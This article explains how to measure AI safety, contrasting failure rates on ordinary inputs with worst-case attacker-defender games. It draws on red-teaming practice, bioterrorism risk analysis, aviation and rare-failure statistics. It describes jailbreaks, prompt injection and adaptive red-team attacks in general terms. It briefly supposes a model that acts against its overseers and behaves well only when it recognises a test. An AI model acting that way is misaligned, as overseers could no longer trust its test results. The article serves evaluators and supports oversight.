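# Measuring AI safety by failure rates and by attacker-defender games

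## Two ways to put a number on an AI system's safety

Evaluating an AI system's safety means running it on test inputs, looking for harmful behaviour, and reporting the result in a form that people can use. A developer may need it to decide whether to release a chatbot, or a hospital to decide whether to buy one. The result is often a single number, which evaluators produce in two ways. They can test the system on the inputs it will meet in ordinary use and count how often it does something harmful. Or they can let an opponent who wants it to cause harm choose the inputs, and measure how much harm the opponent gets it to cause.

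Measuring failure rates is the usual practice in machine learning, while attacker-defender games come from computer security and game theory. *NLG Evaluation* (2026), a survey of how researchers test systems that generate text, explains that a representative sample is enough to measure average performance, but a safety test has to look for misbehaviour everywhere, including in edge cases that are hard to predict. In a pilot count of ten papers on AI alignment, Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, found that four reported worst-case or adversarial results. With so small a sample, the true share could be anywhere from about 17% to 69%.

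### The failure rate

The defence, $d$, is an AI system together with its safeguards, such as filters, standing instructions and human reviewers. $L(d,x)$ is the expected loss when the system receives the input $x$. In the simplest case, the loss is 1 if the system does the harmful thing and 0 if it does not, so $L(d,x)$ is the probability of failure on that input. Even a fixed input has a probability of failure because language models choose their words partly at random, so a model may refuse a request on one try and answer it on the next. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) criticises many safety tests for drawing a single output per prompt, as if a prompt either always produced harm or never did.

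The failure rate is the average of $L$ over an input distribution $P$, meaning the mix of requests or situations that the evaluator has decided to average over:

$$R(d) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim P}\,[\,L(d,x)\,]$$

When the loss is either 0 or 1, $R(d)$ is the share of inputs on which the system does the harmful thing. If some failures are much worse than others, the evaluator can build their severity into $L$, and $R(d)$ is then the expected harm.

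To estimate $R(d)$, an evaluator draws inputs from $P$, runs the system and counts the failures. The estimate has random error, which shrinks as the sample grows, but it is unbiased if the sample comes from $P$ and the count is correct. The choice of $P$ needs more scrutiny than the arithmetic. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, reported in its system card for Claude Opus 5 (July 2026) that the model responded harmlessly to 96.34% of a set of test prompts, a failure rate of 3.66%. Every prompt in that set was harmful or clearly broke the company's usage policy. Most everyday requests do neither, so the failure rate over everyday traffic is presumably far lower, but it can't be calculated from the published figure.

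The rate also measures the whole defence, not just the model. The failure rate on the harmful prompts was 1.46% in the consumer app, where the model runs with Anthropic's standing instructions and always reasons before it answers.

### The worst-case loss and the game value

Now let an attacker choose. The attacker model is the set of stated assumptions about this person's goal, knowledge, access, skill and budget, and it fixes a class $A$ of attacks open to them. An attack $a$ may be one input or a whole plan for choosing inputs one after another. The worst-case loss of the defence $d$ is

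$$W(d) = \max_{a \in A}\, L(d,a)$$

where $L(d,a)$ is the expected loss when the attacker carries out $a$. Game theorists call the attack that reaches this maximum the attacker's best response to $d$. The distribution $P$ has dropped out of the formula, since the rarity of an input in everyday use makes no difference to somebody who can simply type it. In its place stands $A$, and a change in $A$ can move the result as much as a change in the system can.

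Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018) gave an early statement of this contrast for image classifiers in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*. They pointed out that a model with a low expected loss may still do arbitrarily badly on any particular input. They also showed that the second number is harder to estimate, because a sample average gives an unbiased estimate of an expectation, while finding a maximum requires a search that can miss the worst input. The loss produced by the testers' attack is therefore only a lower bound on $W(d)$. The gap can be very large. One defence they re-examined had classified 75% of manipulated images correctly in its original evaluation, but classified none correctly under a stronger attack.

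A third quantity concerns the choice of defence. Let $D$ be the set of defences that the defender could put in place. The game value is the lowest worst-case loss that any of them achieves:

$$V = \min_{d \in D}\, \max_{a \in A}\, L(d,a)$$

The inner part of the formula gives the most harmful attack against each defence, and the outer part gives the defence for which that attack does the least harm. This is a Stackelberg game, because the attacker chooses after seeing the defence. *Incentive-Aware AI Safety via Strategic Resource Allocation* (Kim, Choo and colleagues, 2026) applies such games to AI oversight. The defence may include random inspections.

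Some papers write the formula with its signs and order reversed. *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (2025) treats testing a language model as a game. Each pair of prompt and response gets a reward between −1 and 1, which the defender tries to raise and the attacker tries to lower. The paper proves that if the two sides reach an equilibrium, where neither can gain by changing strategy alone, every prompt has a reward of at least zero, which counts as safe. *MAGIC* (2026), a paper on a related training method, argues that this guarantee holds only on average over the model's random responses, so a single response can still be harmful if others score high enough to offset it. The same caution applies to $W(d)$ as defined above, because it takes the worst attack and then averages over the system's randomness.

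Testing a finished product gives an estimate of $W(d)$ for one defence $d$, though testers sometimes describe the result as the game value $V$. Because $V$ is a minimum over all available defences, it cannot exceed $W(d)$, but it may be far lower if the developer passed over a better design. The testers' figure may also be lower than $W(d)$, because they may have missed the best attack. A measured loss of 5% is therefore compatible with a game value of 1% or 15%. To estimate $V$, an evaluator has to compare several defences, each against the attack that causes it the greatest loss.

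### One assistant, two numbers

This example uses invented figures for an assistant that receives three kinds of request. It is realistic for a system to be safe on nearly all requests but weak on one rare kind.

| Kind of request | Share of all requests | Probability of failure | Contribution to the failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 0.01% | 0.0090% |
| B | 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.0099% |
| C | 0.1% | 20% | 0.0200% |
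| All | 100% | | 0.0389% |

The failure rate is about 0.04%, or one failure in roughly 2,600 requests. An attacker who knows about kind C can send a request of that kind and make the same assistant fail 20% of the time on a single try, which is about 500 times the failure rate. The chance of getting at least one failure is higher over several tries.

Both numbers are correct, but they have different uses. A support manager who wants to know how many incidents to expect in a million ordinary requests should use the first, which gives about 390, while a security officer who wants to know whether a determined person can get the harmful output should use the second. Using one number for the other purpose is misleading. For example, if an attacker adds 10,000 requests of kind C to that million, the expected number of failures rises from about 390 to about 2,390, even though the assistant has not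 changed and 0.04% correctly described the original traffic.

The 20% success rate depends on what the attacker knows. An attacker who had never discovered kind C would do best with kind B and succeed 0.1% of the time, so knowing about kind C raises the success rate by a factor of 200. The 20% is also an average over all requests of kind C. Each request might cause a failure one time in five, or a fifth of them might cause a failure every time and the rest never. In the second case, an attacker who can tell which requests always work would succeed on every try. The table doesn't show which case is true, and finding out would require running the same requests repeatedly.

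Suppose the developer's only alternative is to add a filter that cuts failures on kind C to 2% but strips useful context from some requests of kind B, raising failures there to 0.5%. The overall failure rate rises by about half, to 0.06%, while the worst-case loss drops from 20% to 2%. With only these two designs available, the game value is 2%, which testing the original assistant alone could not have revealed. The failure rate and the worst-case loss rank the designs in opposite orders, so the developer needs a view on who will send the requests to choose between the designs.

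### Testers, judges and attacks

A red team is a group of testers who play the attacker. According to the Georgetown research centre CSET, the name comes from US military exercises during the Cold War, in which the enemy side was red and the home side blue. Cybersecurity practitioners adopted the term, and AI developers borrowed it from them. In AI, red-teaming can mean anything from an afternoon of trying out prompts to an attempt to steal the model, so saying only that a model "passed red-teaming" conveys little.

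The judge is the person, rule or model that decides whether an output counts as a failure. Judges make mistakes, and when the true failure rate is small, those mistakes can account for most of the measured rate. If a judge caught every real failure of the assistant above but also flagged 1% of its harmless answers, the measured failure rate would be about 1.04%, more than twenty-five times the true rate. Equally safe systems can also look different if the judge's errors differ between them. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) construct a case in which attacks succeed half the time against each of two systems, but a judge with 80% accuracy on both reports success rates of 46% for one and 60% for the other.

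Testers fix a static attack in advance, without regard to the defence being tested, and revise an adaptive attack in response to the defence and how it behaves. Static attacks are popular because they take little effort and are easy to repeat. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) argues that researchers now commonly test defences on fixed collections of prompts that worked against earlier models, and that this can easily make a defence look stronger than it is.

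Jailbreaks and prompt injections are two common kinds of attack on language models. A jailbreak gets a model to comply with a request it should refuse, for example by wrapping the request in a role-play. A prompt injection places instructions in material the model reads while working, such as a web page or an email, so that the model follows the attacker instead of its user. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, calls this second kind *indirect* prompt injection and uses "prompt injection" for any attack that exploits the mixing of untrusted text with trusted instructions.

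Testers usually summarise such attacks with an attack success rate, the share of attack goals that the judge considers reached under a stated number of attempts per goal. Chouldechova and colleagues point out that the name is misleading because the fraction counts goals, not attacks. The rate is also an average over the list of goals, though it is easily mistaken for the worst-case loss. If the rate is 10%, an attacker who is content with any of the goals will choose the easiest, where the chance of success may be much higher.

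Anthropic's system card includes an adaptive test as well as fixed prompts. An AI model played an attacker seeking help with cyberattacks. It could make up to 400 calls to the defended model, was told when the safeguards had blocked it, and could go back to an earlier point to try something else. The company reported a very low attack success rate. It also brought in three outside firms. One spent roughly 100 hours and completed one of the example tasks, another spent about 16 hours and completed none, and the third's automated attacker failed at every task with 150 attempts at each. If only the last two had taken part, the outside testers would have had no successes against the same safeguards. These results can't be set against the 3.66% from the fixed prompts to compare the average and worst case, because the company measured that figure without the extra safeguards it runs in production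 and for different harms.

### The order of decisions

Chouldechova and colleagues observe that in many studies, researchers go straight from a vague idea of safety to attack methods, prompt collections and rates, and only later, if at all, ask what the rates measure. An evaluator avoids this by making decisions in roughly the following order.

1. Decide what counts as a failure, how bad each kind of failure is, and who or what will judge. Check the judge's errors on the system under test, since its accuracy elsewhere may not carry over.
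2. Decide where failures are likely to come from. A chance threat is a source of failures that does not choose its inputs in order to cause harm, such as a confused user. A strategic threat is a party that gains from a failure and acts in view of the defence. Many systems face both.
3. For chance threats, state the input distribution, and work out how large a sample the claim requires.
4. For strategic threats, settle whether the question concerns one finished system or a choice among designs. The first calls for the worst-case loss, the second for the game value.
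5. Write down the attacker model, above all what the attacker knows. In the example, knowledge of kind C alone moved the answer from 0.1% to 20%.
6. Choose how the red team will search: with static or adaptive attacks, for how long, and with how many attempts per goal.
7. Decide how to report the results, and whether to combine them. Each number needs its input distribution or attacker model beside it, along with the exact configuration of the system that produced it.

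## Deciding whether a threat is chance or choice

A medical chatbot may recommend a dangerous dose by mistake or because someone deliberately prompted it to. Five questions help an evaluator decide which kind of threat is present, and so whether to measure a failure rate or a worst-case loss.

### The five questions

The first question is whether anyone gains from the failure. A fraudster who wants a fake invoice gains when a chatbot's safeguards fail, unlike a patient who wants the right dose and is given the wrong one. The gain doesn't have to be money, since people also break safeguards out of curiosity or to impress their friends.

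The evaluator next asks whether the person who gains from a failure can choose the input. Someone with a motive but no way to reach the system poses no threat to it. Access may be indirect, since a thief with no account on a company's assistant can still send an email that the assistant will read. If somebody gains from a failure and can choose the input, the threat is strategic. Otherwise the evaluator can treat the failures as chance.

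How strong an attacker the test needs also depends on whether attackers can see the result and try again, and whether others can copy a success. A static attack may fairly represent attackers who never find out what happened, but if they can see the result and retry, the test needs an adaptive attack. A working jailbreak is text that anyone can paste into the same model, so the harm depends on the most skilled attacker, whose work everyone else can reuse.

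The last question is whether a single failure is irrecoverable. The answer affects how low the measured number has to be, but not whether there is an opponent.

### Six threats to an AI system

The table applies the first four questions to six common threats. It omits the fifth because the answer depends on the harm, and both an ordinary error and an attack can be irrecoverable.

| Threat | Does anyone gain? | Can they choose the input? | Can they see the result and retry? | Can others copy a success? | Main measure |
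|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary errors | No | Yes, but not to cause harm | Sometimes | Rarely matters | Failure rate on everyday requests |
| Users who innocently learn what works | Not from the harm | Yes, but not to cause harm | Yes | Yes | Failure rate, measured again as habits change |
| Casual misuse | Yes | Yes | A few times | They mostly copy others | Failure rate on misuse requests, and attack success rate with few attempts |
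| Organised misuse | Yes | Yes | Many times | Yes | Worst-case loss, or game value when choosing a design |
| Prompt injection by third parties | Yes | Part of it | Often, on their own copy | Yes | Worst-case loss over the text that outsiders can plant |
| A model acting against its overseers | Unknown | It chooses its outputs | Perhaps | Yes, across copies of the model | Worst-case loss of the oversight, with the observed rate beside it |

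Users who innocently learn what works are easy to mistake for attackers, because both adapt. For example, patients may notice that the chatbot answers more directly when they leave out their heart condition. This is still a chance threat, because the patients gain nothing from bad advice, but their habit shifts the input distribution towards requests that the chatbot is more likely to get dangerously wrong. In the invented assistant described earlier, if requests of the weak kind C grow from 0.1% to 1% of the total, at the expense of kind B, the failure rate rises from about 0.04% to 0.22%, even though the assistant has not changed. The developer therefore needs to repeat the measurement on recent requests after release.

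Casual misuse involves both chance and choice. Each person has a harmful aim and chooses the words, but most ask outright or paste in something from a forum, and soon give up. There may be enough of these people for an evaluator to treat their requests as a separate input distribution. The 3.66% rate that Anthropic reported on prompts that were harmful or broke its policy is an example of a rate measured this way. Such a rate helps estimate the total harm these people will do, provided that no new jailbreak starts to circulate. A new jailbreak can raise the rate overnight, so the evaluator should also measure an attack success rate with a small number of attempts.

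A failure rate is nearly useless for measuring the risk from organised misuse. Ten successes in a million requests add 0.001 percentage points to the overall rate, too little to notice, but each may be a working piece of malware. The evaluator needs to know what an organised group could get with the time, money and skill it plausibly has.

In prompt injection, the attacker may never see how the victim's assistant responds, but can often subscribe to the same product and test attacks on it, so the evaluator should assume that attackers do see results. The same weakness also causes accidents. If a colleague's email contains "please forward this to the whole team", an assistant may forward it when its user only wanted a summary. The failure rate on ordinary email measures such accidents well, but it doesn't show how the assistant responds to an email written to take it over.

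A model that might act against its overseers is the hardest case to classify, because nobody may know whether it has a goal that failing would serve. If it has no such goal, its misbehaviour is error and the observed failure rate is informative. If it has one and can tell a test from real use, it could behave well in the test, so a low failure rate would be poor evidence of safety. Overseers can avoid settling the question by asking how much harm the model could do if it tried, given its abilities and the checks around it. Their estimate should account for the thousands of copies of the model that a developer may run, since a method that defeats the checks once may work for all of them.

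### High stakes without an opponent

The severity of a harm does not show whether the threat is strategic, so severity alone should not decide between worst-case analysis and failure rates. Spammers adapt to every new filter, so a spam filter faces a strategic threat, although a single unwanted email hardly matters. Floods can kill thousands of people without anyone intending it. Dutch engineers designed the sea defences of central Holland for a water level that they expected once in 10,000 years. They needed an estimate of very rare storms but no model of an opponent, because opening a gap in the dike for repairs does not make a storm more likely.

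The same applies to an AI system that controls a chemical plant. Suppose that each decision has a one-in-a-billion chance of causing an irrecoverable accident, and that the system makes a hundred million decisions a year. The chance of at least one accident is about 10% in a year and 63% over ten years. The operator needs a tail estimate, which is the probability of the rarest and most harmful outcomes, and should report it for the whole life of the plant because no number of good days makes up for one such accident. Bringing in an imaginary opponent could mislead the operator, because the most dangerous input might be a combination of temperature and pressure readings that cannot occur unless someone tampers with the sensors.

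### The dispute over bioterrorism

A natural epidemic may kill as many people as a deliberate release of the same germ. Risk analysts in the United States have argued at length over whether the same method can assess both.

In 2006 the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) completed an assessment that ranked 28 biological agents, such as anthrax, by how many people terrorists might kill with them. It used probabilistic risk assessment, a method that engineers had developed for nuclear reactors. The analysts divided an attack into 17 stages, including the terrorists' choice of agent and target, and asked experts for the probability of each outcome at each stage. They multiplied the probabilities along one path through the stages to get the probability of a complete scenario, typically around one in ten billion, and then multiplied that by the expected number of deaths.

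The National Research Council (2008), in *Department of Homeland Security Bioterrorism Risk Assessment*, advised against using the department's assessment for decisions until the department had corrected it. Some of the council's criticisms concerned arithmetic and presentation, but a central one was that the assessment treated terrorists' decisions as random events, like the weather. The council argued that the probability of an adversary choosing an action should be an output of the analysis, not an input. In its example, if scientists discovered that a biological agent was far more or less effective than they had thought, the model's probability that terrorists would choose it would stay the same.

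As an alternative, the National Research Council proposed models in which the attacker looks for the most damaging option. In one of them, the defender invests, the attacker sees the investments and picks the worst attack, and the defender then uses whatever is in place to limit the damage. The defender chooses the investments that minimize the final damage. That minimum is the game value with the defender's response added as a third step.

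The department and several risk analysts defended the original approach. Ezell and von Winterfeldt (2009), in *Probabilistic risk analysis and bioterrorism risk*, pointed to its use for more than thirty years in industrial safety, environmental protection and medicine. Both sides had a stake in the dispute. Ezell and von Winterfeldt had polled experts for the department, and Gerald Brown, a leading critic, had sat on the Research Council's committee and helped write one of the alternative models. They disagree mainly about a few premises.

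**Is the probability of an attack the same kind of thing as the probability of an earthquake?** Ezell and four colleagues argued in 2010 that there was "no fundamental difference". They defended a common formula:

$$\text{Risk} = P(\text{attack}) \times P(\text{success} \mid \text{attack}) \times \text{consequence}$$

Brown and Cox (2011), in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, replied with an example of a risk ranking that defeats itself. An attacker, unlike an earthquake, can respond to a forecast. Suppose experts rank five possible attacks from most to least likely, and the attacker reads the ranking. The attacker skips the top two, because the defender may have prepared for them, and the bottom two, because they seem unlikely to succeed, and carries out the third. The attacks the experts thought most likely now have a probability of zero. A less confident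 attacker might instead pick whichever attack the experts rated most likely to succeed, and the ranking would then come true even if the experts had drawn it up at random.

Cox (2008), in *Some Limitations of "Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence"*, had already objected that the formula leaves out correlations between its terms. For example, if one of ten doors is unlocked, an intruder who tries one door at random gets in 10% of the time, while an intruder who knows which door is unlocked gets in every time. Multiplying the average chance that an intruder tries a door (10%) by the average chance that it is unlocked (10%), then adding up over the ten doors, gives 10% for both intruders.

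These examples refute the claim that there is no difference in principle. But the ranking defeats itself only if the attacker sees the assessment, and the department's results were classified. Brown and Cox answer that secrecy does not help if attackers can research their options and act on what they find. The problem is more direct for AI developers, because many publish their test results. An attacker who reads that a model fails on 5% of prompts about one subject and 0.1% about another knows to start with the first subject.

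**Can experts build the attacker's reasoning into their probabilities?** DHS (2008) replied to the Research Council that its intelligence analysts had considered terrorists' aims and the likely consequences when they gave their estimates. It added that a member of the committee had accepted in a meeting that this was entirely possible. Ezell and Collins repeated the point in a letter about Brown and Cox's article, calling it an "obvious fact". In their answer, Brown and Cox (2011), in *Making Terrorism Risk Analysis Less Harmful and More Useful*, objected that analysts cannot take account of knowledge they do not have. They referred back to an invented set of attack records:

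| | Type A attacks that succeeded | Type B attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Elite attackers | 500 of 1,000 (50%) | 10 of 11 (91%) |
| Ordinary attackers | 5 of 100 (5%) | 100 of 1,000 (10%) |
| All attackers | 505 of 1,100 (46%) | 110 of 1,011 (11%) |

The defender sees only the bottom row and concludes that type A is the bigger weakness. The attackers know who carried out each attack, so they can see that type B works about twice as often for both groups. Type A looks more successful overall only because the elite attackers have mostly used it. If the defender strengthens defences against type A, attackers will move to type B and succeed more often than before. A developer that ranks jailbreaks by their success rate in its logs could make the same mistake if its most skilled users prefer one technique.

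The argument is strong where attackers know more than the experts. But expert estimates can still be useful when the attacker is intelligent, since analysts with good sources may know a good deal about what a group can do and wants to do.

DHS thought it unreasonable to assume an attacker who always finds the most damaging option. It pointed out that a biological attack involves many steps whose effects are hard to foresee, and that even the US government, after years of modelling, could not always predict the consequences. A realistic model would need the consequences that terrorists *expect*, and nobody had those data. The Research Council, however, did not claim to predict attacks, and it described its estimate as deliberately conservative. An attacker who misjudges the options, or who wants something other than the greatest damage, will do no more harm than the one in the model. The worst-case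 figure is therefore still valid as an upper limit, but it may be a poor forecast.

Ezell and Collins objected that Brown and Cox offered toy examples, with no proof that their methods would work on a full-scale assessment. Brown and Cox answered that one counterexample disproves a general claim. That is logically correct, but a counterexample cannot show how often the error occurs or how much it matters. DHS had some evidence on this point because a simpler parallel analysis had agreed with 75% to 80% of its priorities, but two methods that miss the same problem would also agree.

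The two sides also disagreed about how accurate expert forecasts had been. Brown and Cox cited research by the psychologist Philip Tetlock to argue that expert predictions of political events and conflicts tend to be slightly worse than random guessing. Ezell and Collins pointed to a US military crisis-forecasting project that required 80% accuracy. Brown and Cox replied that, according to an evaluation of the project, a naive model could come close to that target largely by assuming that whatever was happening would continue. Such a model misses the start and end of every conflict. Likewise, when most cases are uneventful, an AI safety test can produce a high score without detecting any of the events that matter.

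Later work brought the two approaches closer together. Merrick and Parnell (2011), in *A Comparative Analysis of PRA and Intelligent Adversary Methods for Counterterrorism Risk Management*, applied both to the screening of shipping containers for radioactive material. They left the choice between them to the analyst, but found it complex to judge directly how attackers would respond to each defence. Breaking the judgement into parts helped. Adversarial risk analysis is one way to do this. *Adversarial Risk Analysis for Counterterrorism Modeling*, by Rios and Rios Insua, explored it as a framework for decisions that involve both intelligent opponents and uncertain outcomes. The defender models the attacker's decision while remaining uncertain about what the attacker wants and believes. According to *An Adversarial-Risk-Analysis Approach to Counterterrorist Online Surveillance* (2019), unlike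 standard game theory, this method does not assume common knowledge, meaning facts that both sides know and know each other to know. It produces the probability of an attack as an output, as the Research Council wanted, and does not require the attacker to be all-knowing, which answers DHS's main complaint. Someone must still estimate what attackers want and believe. In 2023 the National Academies, the Research Council's parent body, still counted adaptive adversaries among the difficulties in assessing the risks of nuclear war and nuclear terrorism.

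### Where to put the protection

The kind of threat also affects how a defender should spend a limited budget. In *Nature plays with dice*, Golany, Kaplan and colleagues (2009) worked out the best way to divide resources among several sites in a model where damage falls linearly as spending rises. They found that a defender facing chance should concentrate resources on the sites where they do the most good, while one facing an attacker should spread them to reduce the potential damage at the most vulnerable sites. Neither solution matches the common practice of proportional allocation.

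The reason is easiest to see in a simplified version. Let $v_i$ be the damage if site $i$ is hit, $p_i$ the probability that chance picks that site, $x_i$ the spending there, and $c$ the reduction in damage per unit spent. The two problems are

$$\min_x \sum_i p_i\,(v_i - c\,x_i) \qquad \text{and} \qquad \min_x \max_i\,(v_i - c\,x_i)$$

If the threat is chance, each unit spent at site $i$ reduces expected damage by $p_i c$, so the best site to spend on stays the best until further spending there has no effect. When an attacker chooses the site, spending helps only if it lowers the damage at the site where an attack would do the most. Once damage there falls to the level of the next worst site, the defender has to spend on both to reduce it further.

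For example, a defender might have three sites to protect, with potential damage of 100, 90 and 80. One site is hit at random, with probabilities of 10%, 30% and 60% respectively. The defender has six units of protection to allocate, and each reduces the damage at one site by 10.

| Spending at the three sites | Expected damage if chance picks | Damage if an attacker picks |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 85 | 100 |
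| 0, 0, 6 (concentrated) | 49 | 100 |
| 3, 2, 1 (spread) | 70 | 70 |
| 2.2, 2, 1.8 (in proportion to damage) | 66 | 78 |

Concentrating the money works best against chance but doesn't help against an attacker, who will go to the first site. Proportional spending is a compromise that is not the best choice against either.

A common objection to treating nature as an opponent is that it wastes protection. The table shows that it does when the defender faces only chance and has the right probabilities, since spreading the money lowers the expected damage by 15 when a reduction of 36 was available. But if the probabilities are really 60%, 30% and 10%, concentrating on the third site leaves an expected damage of 89, while spreading still leaves 70. Brown and Cox recommend a method between these extremes, in which the defender lists every set of probabilities consistent with the evidence and minimises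 the expected loss under the worst of them. This is ordinary averaging if the list contains only one set, and amounts to treating nature as an opponent if it contains every conceivable set. Defenders should therefore hedge against nature only as far as they are unsure of the probabilities.

Hedging against the best attacker can also mean giving up protection against the likely one. The spread allocation limits the damage to 70 whichever site the attacker chooses. But if the defender had good reason to believe that attackers would mistakenly favour the third site, concentrating the money there would reduce the damage to 20. DHS's complaint about all-knowing attackers is strongest in this case.

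Some measures, such as hospital beds or backups, help against both kinds of threat. Zhuang and Bier (2007) note that US policy favoured this "all-hazards" approach, but that the approach does not explicitly consider how terrorists will respond and tends to stress emergency response over prevention. They proposed a model for balancing spending against terrorism and natural disasters in which the attacker's effort depends on the defence.

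### Two sets of figures in aviation

Aviation needs both measures and keeps them separate. The international convention on civil aviation covers accident investigation in one annex and protection against "unlawful interference", such as hijacking and sabotage, in another. Accident investigators who suspect unlawful interference must alert the security authorities.

Aviation statistics also separate accidents from deliberate acts. The International Air Transport Association, which represents airlines, counted 136 deaths in airline accidents in 2015. It excluded 374 deaths on two other flights because it classed them as the result of deliberate acts. A Germanwings co-pilot had flown an airliner into the French Alps, and investigators suspected a bomb on a Metrojet airliner that broke up over Egypt. The exclusion makes sense for an engineer who wants to know whether maintenance and training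 are improving, since neither crash is strong evidence about that. But a traveller who used the accident figure to judge the total danger of flying would have missed almost three quarters of that year's deaths.

A yearly count of attacks depends on how many people tried as well as on how good the defences were, so security officials also send in testers. In 2015 ABC News reported that undercover testers from the Department of Homeland Security had carried mock explosives or banned weapons past US airport screeners in 67 of 70 attempts. Terrorist attacks on American flights were extremely rare at the time, but that gave no assurance about what would happen if more people tried.

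The Germanwings crash also shows why the choice of attackers in a test matters. After the hijackings of September 2001, airlines fitted reinforced cockpit doors that pilots could lock from the inside. The co-pilot used that lock to keep the captain out. Testers who played only hijackers in the cabin would have found the new door a clear improvement and would have had no reason to check whether a pilot could misuse it.

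## Measuring a failure rate and judging what a clean test shows

A failure rate is easy to measure when failures are common, but when they are rare, a test may find none. That could mean the system is safe, or that the sample was too small, the judge missed the failures, or the model recognised the test and behaved differently.

### A rate measured on real traffic

OpenAI's *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) reports how often GPT-5.4, one of the models behind ChatGPT, misbehaved in ordinary use. The failure rates cover about 700,000 conversations between 12 and 26 March.

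The researchers first had to choose an input distribution. They used only conversations from people who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models, and left out business accounts, software that uses the model through OpenAI's API, and conversations with file attachments. A hospital that builds its own product on the API therefore can't assume the same rates apply.

They then defined 20 kinds of failure. "Fabricated facts", for example, covers only cases where the model presents something as true although its written reasoning indicates it isn't. Honest mistakes don't count, so the figure is not the rate of factual errors. Another model, GPT-5 Thinking, judged the last response in each conversation against fixed instructions.

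| Kind of failure | Failures per 100,000 responses | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Fabricated facts | 322.3 | 309–336 |
| Disallowed sexual content | 110.2 | 102–118 |
| Harassment | 63.4 | 58–69 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 15.9 | 13–19 |
| Extremism | 4.6 | 3.1–6.5 |

A 95% interval comes from a procedure that captures the true rate in 95% of samples. The intervals here assume 700,000 independent responses and account only for sampling error, not for the judge's mistakes. The interval for extremism is wide relative to the rate because it is based on only about 32 failures.

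Failure rates on specially chosen prompts can be very different from those in real traffic. OpenAI also keeps a collection of "challenging prompts", real requests that made earlier models misbehave. GPT-5.4 failed on 0.0% of those about non-violent wrongdoing, yet in real traffic it helped with such wrongdoing 11.4 times per 100,000 responses. The two measures can also move in opposite directions. Between GPT-5 and GPT-5.1, failures on violent wrongdoing rose from 1.8% to 4.1% on the challenging prompts but fell from 35.2 to 19.7 per 100,000 responses in real traffic.

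Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, explains why a clean test may reveal little about real use. If all the failures occur on inputs that users often send but the test almost never samples, the test can find no failures even when most real uses fail. A clean test therefore puts no limit on the failure rate in real use unless the evaluator has some reason to think the test inputs and users' inputs have similar distributions.

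Complying with a test prompt may also be harmless. In a published set of 160 "harmful" prompts, Chouldechova and colleagues found a request for tips on using adult dating apps. Of the ten prompts about political activities, they considered only one a clear violation of OpenAI's policy. A high failure rate on such a set partly reflects how its compilers defined failure.

### The rule of three

Suppose that a system fails with probability $p$ on each input drawn from the distribution, and that the trials are independent, so the result of one does not affect the chances in another. The probability of no failures in $n$ trials is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper limit is the value of $p$ at which a clean result would have had only a 5% chance:

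$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad n\ln(1-p) = \ln 0.05 \approx -3$$

When $p$ is small, $\ln(1-p)$ is close to $-p$, so the limit is about $3/n$. Statisticians call this the rule of three, and Kaur credits it to a 1983 paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand. An evaluator needs 299 prompts without a failure to put the rate below 1%. A test with no failures on the 520 harmful requests in AdvBench puts it below 0.57%. A single failure raises the limit to about $4.7/n$.

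The limit means that a clean result would have been unlikely if the rate were above $3/n$, not that the rate has a 95% probability of being below $3/n$.

Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026), in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, point out that "zero is not a rate". One example they cite is a study that found no misgrading in 2,800 runs of a version of OpenAI's o4-mini. By the rule of three, the true rate could still be as high as 0.11%, or about one run in 930.

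Test prompts are often not independent, because their writers turn one idea into many variants. If a model refuses one variant, it will probably refuse the others too. A standard correction, which Kaur recommends as a first approximation, replaces $n$ with an effective sample size:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

Here $m$ is the average number of prompts in a family of variants and $\rho$ is the correlation between results within a family. With families of 25 and a correlation of 0.1, 520 prompts carry about as much information as 153 independent ones, and the upper limit rises from 0.57% to about 2%.

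Drawing several responses to each prompt causes a similar problem. Anthropic sampled five responses to each of 328 prompts from Claude 2, an early model, and reported that 4 of the prompts produced a harmful response. As Kaur notes, this gives an interval of 0.33% to 3.09% for the share of prompts that produced a harmful response. The share of responses that were harmful is what matters to users, but we can't calculate it because Anthropic did not publish the number of harmful responses.

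The rule also assumes that the judge knows what to look for. Williams and colleagues searched their traffic for kinds of misalignment that nobody had listed. They assumed that the search would reliably notice a new kind only if it appeared at least ten times, and they allowed for up to ten new kinds. They found none, but given those assumptions they could rule out only kinds with a rate above 0.00286%, nearly seven times the limit the rule of three gives for 700,000 trials.

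### When a clean result is evidence of safety

An upper limit does not show how much a clean result should change anyone's mind. Kaur measures this with a likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the clean result if the failure rate is $p$, divided by its probability if the rate is lower. The main case compares $p$ with half of $p$, because a 50% reduction is the improvement that safety reports most often claim:

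$$\Lambda = \left(\frac{1-p}{1-p/2}\right)^n$$

A ratio of 1 means the result is no evidence either way. The table shows the ratio for 520 prompts without a failure, and how that result changes the beliefs of someone who thought the two rates equally likely before the test.

| Rates compared | Likelihood ratio | Probability of the higher rate after the test |
|---|---|---|
| 1% and 0.5% | 0.07 | 7% |
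| 0.1% and 0.05% | 0.77 | 44% |
| 0.01% and 0.005% | 0.97 | 49% |

Passing 520 prompts without a failure is strong evidence that a system's failure rate is below about 1%. But it barely distinguishes a rate of 0.1% from 0.05%, because a clean result is likely at either rate. A system with a true rate of 0.1% has a 59% chance of passing all 520 prompts.

The meaning of one failure in 500 tests depends on which failure rates the evaluator is comparing. If the rates are 0.1% and 0.05%, one failure raises the probability of the higher rate from 50% to 61%, a bigger change than a clean result produces. But one failure still favours a rate of 0.5% over 1%, because a 1% rate would produce about five failures on average.

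Kaur then asks how rare a failure can be before a clean test of any affordable size stops being informative. Halving the odds of the higher rate takes about $1.39/p$ prompts, so with 100,000 prompts the limit is a rate of about 0.0014%. This calculation assumes that:

- the alternative is half the rate in question,
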